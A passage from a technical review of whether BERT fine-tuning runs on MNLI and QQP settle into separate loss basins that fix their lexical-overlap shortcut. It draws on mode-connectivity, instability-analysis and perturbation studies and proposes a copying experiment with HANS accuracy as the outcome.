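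The claim most at risk is that the clusters are separate low points that trap training. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) defines the barrier relevant to escaping from a basin B as

Δ_B = (lowest loss anywhere on the boundary of B) − (loss at the minimum inside B)

A straight line out of the basin crosses the boundary, and the loss there is at least as high as the lowest loss on the boundary. The barrier on the line is therefore only an upper limit on Δ_B. The nearly flat curved paths between BERT runs lower this limit almost to zero, so barrier height alone gives little reason to expect a run to stay in its cluster.

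Noise in training could also keep a run in its cluster, even if a low-loss path leads out. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that the loss surface curves more steeply along low-loss paths than at the minima they join, like a level valley that narrows in the middle. Noisy training steps run up the walls more often where the valley is narrow, which on balance pushes the weights back towards the wider ends, even where the floor is flat. If the same holds for BERT, the clusters could trap runs without being separate regions of low loss, but nobody has measured the curvature along the paths between these runs.

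## Whether runs change cluster during fine-tuning

The MNLI clusters come from finished runs, so they do not show when a run entered its cluster or whether more training would have moved it. Juneja and colleagues claim that basins trap some runs during fine-tuning, and that early measurements might therefore reveal a run's final strategy. Both claims are about a run committing to a strategy, which could mean several different events.

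### Three events that could count as commitment

A run could count as committed once any of these has happened:

- a loss barrier has appeared on the straight line between it and another run;
- its cluster has stopped changing;
- its out-of-distribution behaviour, such as its HANS-LO accuracy, has stopped changing.

Every run starts from almost the same weights, so all pairs are connected at first, and barriers appear only as the runs move apart. Two runs with a barrier between them may still change cluster later. The clustering uses the gaps between all pairs, so a run can switch cluster because other runs have moved. Behaviour can also keep changing after a run's cluster is fixed.

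Observing a run from start to finish can show that it stopped changing cluster, but not whether a different order of the later examples could have led it to another one. To find that out, researchers have to copy the run partway through and continue the copies with different random seeds.

### Three snapshots of the QQP runs

Juneja and colleagues checked whether their 100 runs on QQP, the duplicate-question task, changed cluster during fine-tuning. At three stages, they measured the convexity gap between every pair of runs on the QQP validation set and clustered the runs again.

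As training continued, runs in the smaller cluster near the boundary tended to drift towards the larger cluster, while runs near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins are distinct local minima that can trap training, and that longer training will not necessarily move a run out of the smaller cluster.

Some of the drift may be measurement noise. The gaps were measured on 512 examples per pair, so a run near the boundary may be there partly by chance, and a second measurement would then tend to place it nearer the larger group. But noise would also pull the central runs back towards the middle, and they moved the other way, so their growing separation is the stronger result.

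In this experiment, staying in a cluster does not show that a run has settled on a strategy. Cluster membership predicts scores on PAWS-QQP, the diagnostic set for this task, but those scores do not clearly measure reliance on word overlap. Juneja and colleagues did not repeat the tracking on MNLI, where HANS-LO accuracy measures that reliance more directly.

### Whether the basins trap runs

All three snapshots come from the standard three-epoch recipe, so the experiment does not show what happens to a run that trains for longer than usual. The learning rate also falls during a run, which could make any run look settled near the end. (The paper's appendix describes a linear schedule "for weight decay" after the warm-up, but this is probably a slip, since Google's script lowers the learning rate.)

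The training algorithm scales each update by the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps gives a rough estimate of how far a run can still move. With a warm-up over the first tenth of training and a linear decline to zero, the last of the three epochs contains about 12 percent of the total and the last tenth of the run about 1 percent. A run could therefore stay in its cluster just because its steps have become too small for it to leave.

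Training the finished runs further at a constant learning rate, such as the original peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵, would distinguish these explanations. If runs near the center of the smaller cluster then moved to the larger one while their QQP loss stayed low, their earlier stability came mostly from the decaying learning rate. If they stayed in the smaller cluster for several more epochs, something in the loss surface or the training noise would have to be keeping them there.

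Restarting runs at progressively higher learning rates would measure how strong the trap is by finding the lowest rate at which they begin to leave. Lubana and colleagues saw a similar threshold in image classifiers, which usually stopped relying on a planted cue only when the learning rate was large. The same test would be needed on the larger cluster, because a high enough rate can push any run out of its basin and damage the pretrained weights. If runs moved from the smaller cluster to the larger one much more often than the reverse, that would suggest that the smaller cluster is less stable, not a permanent trap.

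BERT runs are connected by curved paths along which the loss stays level, which is another reason for caution about the phrase "distinct local minima". If training noise confines the runs despite these paths, they are "trapped" because of how training behaves, not because higher loss surrounds the basin.

### Predicting the final strategy early

The case for early prediction combines two findings. Convexity gaps calculated from MNLI's training loss predict HANS-LO accuracy with a correlation of 0.70, so measuring them requires no validation or diagnostic set. Runs also tend to stay in their cluster late in training. Juneja and colleagues say in one passage that early detection is possible, but elsewhere only that final heuristics "may be predicted early".

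Neither finding shows that a run's final cluster can be predicted early in training. The correlation of 0.70 comes from finished runs, and stability late in training does not imply that clusters are recognisable early on. Early in training, runs have barely left their shared starting point, so the gaps between them are small and measurement noise matters most. This is also when a forecast would save the most computation.

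A proper test would use each run's position at an early checkpoint to predict its final HANS-LO accuracy, then score the predictions on runs not used to fit the predictor. It would also compare this predictor with simpler ones, such as the distance between the runs' weights or the HANS-LO accuracy at the same checkpoint. The gaps between finished runs explain only about half of the variance in HANS-LO accuracy, so gaps between early checkpoints may well explain less.

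The calculation would take little compute once some reference runs existed. Comparing a new run with 20 reference runs at nine points on each line, with 512 examples per point, takes about 92,000 predictions, or a quarter of one pass through MNLI. But finding out which cluster generalizes better would first require a diagnostic set. The method would save the most effort if the clusters also predicted behaviour that no existing test measures.

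### Longer fine-tuning and the lexical shortcut

Several studies have found that out-of-distribution accuracy keeps rising after in-distribution accuracy has levelled off, which seems to conflict with early commitment. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base with five seeds for 20 epochs instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on MNLI and QQP stopped improving after about epoch 3, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP rose until about epoch 10.

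They selected each run's best checkpoint by ordinary accuracy and compared the average scores with published results for BERT-base. On HANS as a whole, their models scored 62.5 percent, compared with 53.8 in the HANS paper, while MNLI accuracy was almost the same (84.5 compared with 84.0). The gain on PAWS-QQP was smaller, from 33.5 to 36.1 percent.

The models averaged 75.8 percent on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, counting entailed and non-entailed pairs together. Even if they got every entailed pair right, they must have got at least 52 percent of the non-entailed pairs right. The 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues, which trained for only three epochs, averaged 28 percent on the non-entailed pairs, and the best run scored 55 percent.

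Tu and colleagues attribute the late gains to rare counterexamples in the training data. They found 727 MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but the label is not entailment. The HANS paper counted only 261, so the two searches must have used different rules for matching words. With 727 counterexamples, about one in 17 batches of 32 contains one. The loss on high-overlap, non-entailed training pairs took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, much longer than the average loss did. HANS accuracy fell sharply when Tu and colleagues removed such pairs from the training data, but not when they removed the same number of random pairs.

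A probable explanation is that a model learns the ordinary pairs first, so the rare counterexamples account for a growing share of the remaining loss. Three epochs may be too few for the model to learn fully from them.

Longer fine-tuning appears to raise the scores of all runs without making them alike. Across the five seeds, the standard deviation on the whole lexical-overlap part was 4.9 points. McCoy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 12 points on the non-entailed half, which corresponds to about 6 points on the whole part if accuracy on entailed pairs hardly varies. With only five runs, the 4.9-point figure is a rough estimate.

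### A falling heuristic score can mislead

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing models after one epoch and after six. They fine-tuned each model six times, with different seeds and up to two learning rates, and reported medians. Their heuristic score is accuracy on the diagnostic pairs where the lexical shortcut is right minus accuracy on those where it is wrong, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores 100.

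The table gives their results on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, in percent, after one epoch and after six. BERT-mini is a much smaller version of BERT, with 11 million weights. The last column, which is not in the paper, averages the accuracies on the two halves.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Heuristic score | Average of the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
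| BERT-mini | 71.8 → 76.0 | 95.1 → 63.7 | 3.8 → 35.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 | 49.5 → 49.5 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 | 50.5 → 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 | 59.4 → 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 | 54.6 → 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 4.2 | 90.6 → 96.0 |

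The heuristic score falls in every row, but for BERT-base and BERT-mini this is mostly because they answered "entailment" less often. After six epochs, BERT-base answered "entailment" for 62.0 percent of the entailed pairs and 56.5 percent of the non-entailed ones, so it could hardly tell them apart, and BERT-mini could not tell them apart at all. RoBERTa-base and BERT-large did learn to separate the two kinds of pair.

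This result for BERT-base does not fit well with the other studies. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' runs correctly classified at least 93 percent of the entailed lexical-overlap pairs after three epochs, and Tu and colleagues found an average of 75.8 percent, far above 52.8. The studies used different training code, learning rates and numbers of epochs, any of which could explain the discrepancy. It is still safer to say that BERT-base stops answering "entailment" automatically during long fine-tuning than that it always learns the syntax.

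The effect is also weaker on other tasks. On duplicate-question detection, RoBERTa-large's heuristic score fell only from 76.0 to 70.9. On the task of judging whether a passage answers a question, the score of ELECTRA, another pretrained model, hardly changed between the first and sixth epochs. Bandel and colleagues suggest that some models may stop relying on the shortcut before the first epoch ends, since ELECTRA-large's score was higher in the middle of that epoch.

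Neither study shows individual runs changing strategy, because averages and medians over seeds can rise whether the worst runs catch up or all runs improve together. Training on a longer schedule also differs from continuing a finished run. If the learning rate declines linearly, it is still about half its peak after three epochs of a six-epoch run, but it has reached zero at the end of a three-epoch run. The gains could therefore come from runs that had not yet settled into a strategy.

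### Behaviour that does not settle

Some models' out-of-distribution behaviour may never stop changing during fine-tuning. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of larger language models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 inference examples, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They tested the models on seven out-of-distribution sets, including HANS, throughout each run. The OPT models' accuracy swung widely and unpredictably, while the OLMo2 models' accuracy did not.

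Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether gains on one test set correlate with gains on another when ordinary accuracy is held constant. The correlation depended on the model, and for some pairs of test sets even its sign differed between models. A run whose HANS performance has settled may therefore still be changing on another test.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found even sharper reversals during pretraining. In one test, the model is given a sum after examples whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, so a model following the pattern answers 4 instead of working out the sum. The accuracy of OLMo3-32B was 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, zero after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. Pretraining may differ from fine-tuning in this respect, but two matching QQP snapshots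 would not rule out that a run changed cluster and returned between them.

### Late change inside one basin

A run could commit to a cluster early and still improve on HANS late in training, because its behaviour can change without it crossing a loss barrier. Linearly connected runs in the syntactic cluster differ widely on HANS-LO, for example. A run could enter a basin early and then move within it as the model learns from the rare counterexamples. All runs could also improve while keeping roughly the same ranking.

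Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) offer some support for gradual building in *The Heuristic Core*. They reproduced the late rise in HANS accuracy in a fine-tuned BERT, then removed half or 70 percent of its attention heads and feed-forward layers to find subnetworks that kept its performance on MNLI. They repeated the search with 12 seeds, which changed the pruning but not the fine-tuning. Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed almost completely on HANS. The same nine appeared when they pruned the checkpoint from just before HANS accuracy began to rise.

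Four of the nine heads mainly compare words that occur in both sentences, as a lexical shortcut requires. The better strategy also depends on these heads. Disabling three of the nine lowered accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7 to 3.6 percent, while MNLI accuracy fell only from 83.3 to 80.4 percent. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns simple features and later adds heads that build on them, instead of switching to a separate circuit.

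This shows that late improvement can reuse the model components behind an early shortcut. It doesn't show that the run stays in one basin, because they didn't measure loss barriers. They also suggest that the attention heads may already detect repeated words in pretrained BERT. If so, every run would start with these heads, and finding them before and after the improvement would be little evidence of which strategy a particular run had settled into.

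Because runs can change cluster late in fine-tuning, the lexical cluster on MNLI may consist of slow runs. Its mean scores, 83.9 percent on MNLI and 9.6 percent on HANS-LO, are close to the 83.8 and 3.6 percent that Bandel and colleagues report for BERT-base after one epoch. The syntactic cluster, at 84.4 and 30.1 percent, looks more like a later stage of the same process. However, runs that were only slow should lag on every kind of HANS pair, and the lexical runs tended to do slightly better than the others on non-entailed constituent pairs.

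Measuring convexity gaps between checkpoints of a single long run would help show whether runs change cluster. If the gap between epoch 3 and epoch 10 stayed small while HANS-LO accuracy rose, the run would have improved without leaving its basin. A large gap would mean that a barrier separates the two checkpoints, and comparing the later one with other runs would then show whether the run had changed cluster. The same measurements on the twelve lexical runs would show whether more training takes them into the syntactic cluster.

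## Finding the moment of commitment by copying and perturbing runs

Researchers have tested for commitment by copying runs partway through training, first with image classifiers trained from scratch and later with BERT and a larger language model. So far they have mainly measured the loss barriers between the copies, rather than comparing the strategies the copies learned.

### Copying a run at step k

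Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the procedure, which they call instability analysis:

1. Train a network for *k* steps and make two copies of it.
2. Train both copies to the end, giving each its own order of examples and its own random changes to the images, such as flips.
3. Measure the error of 30 evenly spaced models on the straight line between the finished copies.
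4. Subtract the average error of the two copies from the highest error on the line.

The result is the network's instability at step *k*. Frankle and colleagues averaged it over nine combinations of starting weights and data order, and counted a network as stable if its instability was below 2 percentage points. Every network becomes stable eventually, because copies made at the last step are identical, so the useful result is how early this happens.

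| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

In every network except LeNet, copies made at the start, with the same random weights but different data orders, were far from connected, and error in the middle of the line between them rose to the level of random guessing. The table uses error on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step Frankle and colleagues examined.

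Copies made later in training also have less time to move apart, which could produce the same pattern without any commitment. To test this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying and trained the copies for the full number of steps. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the instability was indistinguishable from that in the original experiment, so the shorter training time after copying did not explain the result.

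They also applied the test to networks with most of their weights removed. These sparse networks reached full accuracy only when their copies were linearly connected. By contrast, BERT runs on opposite sides of a barrier have almost the same MNLI accuracy.

### Image models fine-tuned from one checkpoint

Fine-tuning begins with trained weights, so a run might have committed before its first step. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found this pattern in image models. They fine-tuned a classifier pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays, natural images, clip art and quick drawings. There was no barrier between two runs that started from the pretrained weights, and some models on the straight line between their final weights did slightly better than either run. Runs trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when they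 started from the same weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues also measured how flat the region between the fine-tuned runs was. For natural images, the average error rate in the region was 21.1 percent, and the error at a random point differed from that by less than 0.4 points on average. The weights of the two fine-tuned runs were also much closer together than those of two runs trained from scratch (a distance of 193 against 815). On chest X-rays, the distances were similar (200 against 255), but still only the runs from scratch had a barrier between them, so distance alone does not explain which runs are connected.

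The BERT results of Juneja and colleagues contradict this picture, since their runs also start from one checkpoint but have barriers between them. They suggest that a pretrained model may favour a small set of basins instead of one. They offer two reasons why text might differ from images. Image classifiers may mostly combine local textures and curves, while a syntactic analysis has to fit the whole sentence. The image experiments also used settings in which training is close to linear early on, so different runs may enter their basin in a nearly convex landscape. Juneja and colleagues tested neither explanation. Neyshabur and colleagues limited their study to images, noting that transfer learning for text differs in its data and pretraining methods.

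Sample size may also explain part of the contrast, because Neyshabur and colleagues compared two runs per dataset. Two random BERT runs on MNLI belong to the same cluster with probability 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79. If every dataset had a minority cluster as large as the one on MNLI, an experiment with one pair of runs on each of four datasets would still find no pair in different clusters about 39 percent of the time (0.79⁴). The result from Neyshabur and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence against barriers between most pairs than against a small second basin.

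### Adding one controlled perturbation

In the test of Frankle and colleagues, the copies receive different randomness at every step after *k*, so the test cannot show whether one small difference at step *k* would have been enough to separate them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the continuing randomness. They copied a network at a chosen step, made one small change to the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Without the change, the two copies finish with identical weights, so any difference between them comes from the change.

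They express the size of a perturbation relative to the network's weights at random initialization. A size of 0.01 means a change about 1 percent as large as those weights. The direction of the change comes from one of two sources:

- A *batch perturbation* follows the gradient from one extra batch of examples, so it resembles an extra training step.
- A *Gaussian perturbation* adds random noise to all the weights, apart from biases and normalization weights.

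A single perturbation disturbs training less than different randomness at every step, so the barrier it causes is a lower bound on the barrier that ordinary training noise would cause. Kwok and colleagues compared the two directly on ResNet-20, and their results agreed with this.

Small networks trained from scratch are very sensitive to perturbations at the start of training. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at initialization produced a barrier, even though the change was smaller than the rounding differences between runs on ordinary hardware. The same perturbations produced much lower barriers when made 0.5 percent of the way through training. Halfway through training, only a 10 percent perturbation produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers.

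Pretrained image models are far more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late pretraining checkpoints, perturbations of up to 1 percent produced barriers that rounded to 0.00. The finished copies were still 38 to 41 units apart in weight space, and this distance hardly changed with the size of the perturbation. Two runs can move apart without a barrier forming between them, so weight distance is a poor measure of commitment.

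### Results for BERT and OLMo

For BERT, Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned published MultiBERTs checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, when pretraining ended. The five tasks were two entailment tasks (QNLI and RTE), paraphrase (MRPC), sentiment (SST-2) and grammaticality (CoLA). They left out MNLI and QQP to save computation. They used the usual learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and trained on QNLI for three epochs with batches of 128.

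For all three checkpoints, earlier perturbations during fine-tuning led to larger barriers. BERT therefore becomes less sensitive during fine-tuning, as image models do, although the size of the perturbation mattered more for BERT. More pretraining did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable, and on QNLI and RTE the fully pretrained checkpoint had the largest barriers. Kwok and colleagues suggest that BERT may have overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle. They point to the fully pretrained checkpoint's lower accuracy on these two tasks before fine-tuning, shown in percent in the table.

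| Task | Training examples | Before fine-tuning: 20,000 / 200,000 / 2 million steps | After fine-tuning: 20,000 / 200,000 / 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 105,000 | 54 / 52 / 44 | 84 / 89 / 91 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 53 / 53 / 47 | 64 / 64 / 66 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 32 / 32 / 69 | 77 / 83 / 85 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 51 / 48 / 49 | 88 / 91 / 92 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 57 / 38 / 61 | 72 / 77 / 84 |

The accuracies before fine-tuning are weak evidence for this explanation. Pretraining gives BERT no classifier head for these tasks, so its predictions before fine-tuning come from an untrained head. The only two scores on RTE, 47 and 53, add up to 100, and 32 and 69 on MRPC add up to about 100. That is expected if the untrained head gave nearly every example the same label and the checkpoints differed only in which label that was. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate on all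 five tasks. The barriers are still larger on QNLI and RTE, but the cause is unknown.

The same pattern appeared in OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Barriers were higher when fine-tuning started from a later checkpoint and when the perturbation was earlier or larger.

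Image transformers can show the effect too. Kwok and colleagues compared two vision transformers of 86 million weights. The one that had received extra training on ImageNet before being fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had barriers about ten times as high as the other's. The difference between Neyshabur's connected image models and the disconnected BERT runs may therefore depend on the architecture or the amount of pretraining as well as on the kind of data. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

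On at least MRPC and QNLI, the barrier between two fine-tuned BERT runs contains information that the distance between their weights does not. Barrier height rose steadily with distance in ResNet-20, but the two had little or no correlation in fine-tuned BERT, and almost none on QNLI and CoLA. Barriers did correlate with differences in last-layer activations on MRPC and QNLI, the two tasks for which Kwok and colleagues report the comparison. The 100 MNLI runs may behave differently, since distance separated them about as well as the convexity gap did.

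### Why sensitivity falls

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, looked for the step at which small perturbations stop mattering. They trained two copies of a network with identical randomness and perturbed one by only 10⁻⁷. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a substantial barrier appeared between the copies only when they made the change before about step 2,500 and compared the copies after that step. In those cases, the copies also disagreed more often on test images. In ResNet-20, the corresponding point came between steps 100 and 500.

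To explain the change, they tracked a quantity called the empirical neural tangent kernel. For training examples *i* and *j*, it is

H_ij = ⟨∂f(x_i)/∂θ, ∂f(x_j)/∂θ⟩

where *f* is the network's output, θ is its weights, and the brackets multiply the two lists of derivatives entry by entry and add up the products. The kernel measures how much a small training step on example *j* changes the output on example *i*. A high value means that learning from one example strongly affects the other.

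The kernel changed greatly at the start of training and much less afterwards, slowing at about the same step as sensitivity dropped. Later kernels still changed but stayed within a narrow range of directions, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues call a cone. This suggests that while the kernel is changing fast, a small difference in weights changes how the next examples affect the network, so the two copies learn different things from the same data and move further apart; once the kernel settles, the same examples change both copies in nearly the same way. Zhou, Yang and colleagues present the link as a conjecture, and the evidence from timing is a correlation in two small image networks.

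The exact step also depends on the test. Frankle and colleagues found that VGG-16 was stable from step 1,000 and ResNet-20 from step 2,000, the reverse of the order found with the other test. Their test adds noise at every step and counts a network as stable if error rises by no more than 2 points, while the other makes a single tiny change and measures loss. The image results support the claim that sensitivity falls early in training from scratch, but they don't show when it falls for BERT.

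### What may hold a run in place afterwards

Di Carlo and colleagues derive the pull of training noise towards the wider parts of a level valley from a simplified landscape with two directions:

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The loss is zero all along the line x = 0, so a run can move along *y* without going uphill. But g(y) sets how steeply the loss rises on either side, so the valley is narrower where g(y) is larger. Noise constantly pushes the run off the valley floor. If the noise has strength *T*, the average squared distance from the floor is T/g(y). The average force along *y* is then

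−½ g′(y) × T/g(y) = −(T/2) × g′(y)/g(y),

which is the slope of an effective loss of (T/2) ln g(y). (The paper's formula has *T* in place of T/2, because it drops the ½ from *V*. The direction of the force is the same.) The minus sign means that the force points towards smaller values of g(y), where the valley is wider.

The effect can be large in a network because many directions contribute. Suppose the curvature in the middle of a path is four times as high as at the ends. With one such direction, a run that had wandered for a long time would be half as likely to be at a given point in the middle as at one near an end. With ten such directions, it would be about a thousand times less likely (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Di Carlo and colleagues measured part of the curvature spectrum along one path in an image classifier, and all of the measured part rose towards the middle.

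The noise strength *T* is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. When Di Carlo and colleagues placed models partway along a path and trained them while keeping them close to it, the models moved back to the nearest end, even when the loss rose slightly on the way. They returned faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts. They also returned faster with Adam, the training algorithm used for BERT, than with plain gradient descent.

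In BERT's recipe, this push fades as the learning rate falls to zero, so if noise confines a BERT run to its cluster, it probably does so mainly in the middle of fine-tuning.

Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the copying test with ResNet-20, measuring curvature as well as loss. As the copying point moved later, the loss barrier between the finished copies fell quickly, but a bump in curvature remained on the line between them. The copies could therefore still settle in different places after the loss barrier had disappeared, so a copying test that uses only loss barriers may put the moment of commitment too early.

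### A copying test with HANS as the outcome

There seems to be no published copying experiment on BERT with HANS accuracy as the outcome. Kwok and colleagues come closest, but they did not use MNLI, and they compared the copies by loss barriers and activations. The QQP snapshots of Juneja and colleagues followed runs through fine-tuning without copying them. The missing experiment could use the published MNLI models as reference runs:

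1. Fine-tune several parent runs on MNLI with the standard three-epoch recipe and different seeds. Save each one at the start, after about 1, 3 and 10 percent of training, and at the end of the first and second epochs.
2. From each saved state, train a copy to the end with a new order of examples. The finished parent serves as the other member of the pair.
3. Measure convexity gaps between each finished run and the reference runs, and use them to assign the run to the lexical or the syntactic cluster.
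4. Measure HANS-LO accuracy for every finished run.

The saved state should include Adam's running averages of past gradients. If a copy started with empty averages, its first steps would be too large, because the original BERT recipe leaves out Adam's bias correction. The copies could then diverge for a reason unrelated to the order of the examples.

Copies made at step 0 would share the classifier head's starting weights, whereas McCoy and colleagues varied both those weights and the order of examples. If the starting weights partly determine which cluster a run ends up in, these copies would end up in the same cluster more often than two independent runs do. Comparing them with pairs of runs whose heads start from different weights would show how much the head contributes.

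**The number of pairs.** Suppose that a saved run has not committed at all, so each copy has a 12 percent chance of joining the lexical cluster, independently of the other. The chance that the two copies end in different clusters is

2 × 0.12 × 0.88 ≈ 0.21.

The chance that 13 such pairs all agree is (1 − 0.2112)¹³ ≈ 0.046, so finding no disagreement among 13 pairs from independent parents would reject "not yet committed" at the 5 percent level. Twelve pairs would not be quite enough, because the probability would be 0.058. Using 13 parents and all six saved states would take as much computation as about 76 full runs, fewer than the 100 that McCoy and colleagues trained.

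Rejecting "not yet committed" would not show that every run has committed. Saved states may differ in their chance *p* of producing a lexical run. The expected rate of disagreement is then

2 × [0.12 × 0.88 − Var(p)],

where 0.12 is the average of *p*. The rate is 21 percent if every state has the same chance, and it falls to zero if every state has a chance of either 0 or 1. If the true rate were 10 percent, so that runs were about halfway to commitment, 13 pairs would still all agree about a quarter of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent would take 59 pairs without a disagreement.

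It would be more efficient to train the parents first and copy only those that end in the lexical cluster. Otherwise, most pairs would contain only syntactic runs. There is also a 19 percent chance that none of 13 parents would be lexical, and the experiment would then provide little evidence about when lexical runs commit. If a saved state had not committed, its copy would have only a 12 percent chance of becoming lexical. Copies from two different lexical parents would both become lexical with probability 0.12² ≈ 0.014, so if both did, that would be enough to reject the hypothesis that the saved states had not committed. Finding two lexical parents would take about 17 runs on average.

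Clusters explain only about 29 percent of the variance in HANS-LO accuracy, so a run could commit to a cluster before its score is determined. The scores of two unrelated runs typically differ by about 17 points (the square root of the average squared difference). Copies that always ended in the same cluster but were otherwise unrelated would still differ by about 15 points, and distinguishing 15 from 17 would take roughly a hundred pairs. A much smaller difference between copies would be easier to detect, and would mean that the run had also committed to a level of reliance on word overlap.

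Copies made late in fine-tuning may agree just because the learning rate is too low by then for them to change much. Frankle and colleagues addressed this by restarting the learning-rate schedule, but longer fine-tuning by itself raises HANS accuracy and may change how many runs are lexical. The restarted copies would therefore need a new baseline from independent runs of the same total length.

A second version of the experiment could keep the later order of examples fixed and perturb each copy once, by about the size of a training step, as Kwok and colleagues did. If the perturbed copies ended in the same cluster but the copies trained on reordered examples did not, the order of the later examples would decide the outcome. If the perturbed copies also separated, the run would be so sensitive at that point that almost any difference could change its cluster.

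The rate of disagreement would also limit how well the final cluster could be predicted early in training. If copies from a given step still ended in different clusters 21 percent of the time, no measurement of the weights saved at that step could predict the final cluster better than the overall 12 percent rate does.

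## What decides which basins fine-tuning can reach

All 100 MNLI runs of BERT started from the same pretrained weights, so they show only how much the seed can change from that one starting point. The two clusters could be a general result of fine-tuning or depend on the particular weights Google released. Researchers have since varied the starting point by using a differently pretrained model, training the classifier head before the rest of the network, and repeating pretraining with new seeds.

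### RoBERTa

RoBERTa's developers kept BERT's architecture but pretrained the model for longer, masked different words each time it saw a passage, and dropped the task of predicting whether one passage follows another. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI, the runs did much better than BERT's on HANS-LO, and their heatmap of convexity gaps had no clear blocks. The gaps were still about as large as those between BERT runs. Longer pretraining therefore did not remove the barriers, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that it does not consistently make fine-tuning more stable.

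A barrier between two BERT runs gives some information about their HANS-LO accuracy, but a barrier between two RoBERTa runs gives little, because ordering the RoBERTa runs by HANS-LO accuracy revealed no groups. The match between barriers and strategies on MNLI may therefore depend on BERT's pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues suggest that BERT's simple division into basins may be a sign that a model would benefit from longer pretraining. However, comparing BERT with RoBERTa can't isolate the effect of pretraining length, because the two models also differ in their pretraining objective and settings.

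For his master's thesis, *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) fine-tuned 30 copies of RoBERTa-base on MNLI with different seeds, using the same settings as McCoy and colleagues. He compared their results on HANS with the published outputs of the 100 BERT runs. The table gives accuracy in percent on some of the non-entailed subcases, with standard deviations in brackets.

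| Non-entailed subcase | BERT, range | BERT, mean | RoBERTa, range | RoBERTa, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0–66 | 19 (17) | 67–99 | 91 (6) |
| Prepositional phrase | 4–76 | 41 (18) | 67–90 | 83 (5) |
| Relative clause | 9–67 | 33 (14) | 57–86 | 77 (6) |
| Conjunction | 12–72 | 45 (15) | 53–82 | 67 (8) |
| Passive | 0–4 | 1 (1) | 1–41 | 18 (10) |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 0–35 | 12 (7) | 34–67 | 50 (7) |
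| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 2–42 | 17 (8) | 35–74 | 54 (9) |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 0–3 | 0 (1) | 0–7 | 2 (1) |

The first five rows make up HANS-LO, on which RoBERTa averages 67 percent and BERT 28 percent. On subject-object swaps, the worst RoBERTa run did slightly better than the best BERT run. The seed also matters less for RoBERTa on HANS-LO as a whole. RoBERTa's standard deviation there is at most about 7 points, compared with 12 for BERT, because the standard deviation of an average cannot exceed the average of the separate standard deviations.

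Passives show the opposite pattern. Every BERT run failed on them, whereas RoBERTa runs scored from 1 to 41 percent. The seed therefore affects different constructions in the two models. It matters most for those the model gets right some of the time, and little for those it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. This is partly because scores close to 0 or 100 percent have little room to vary.

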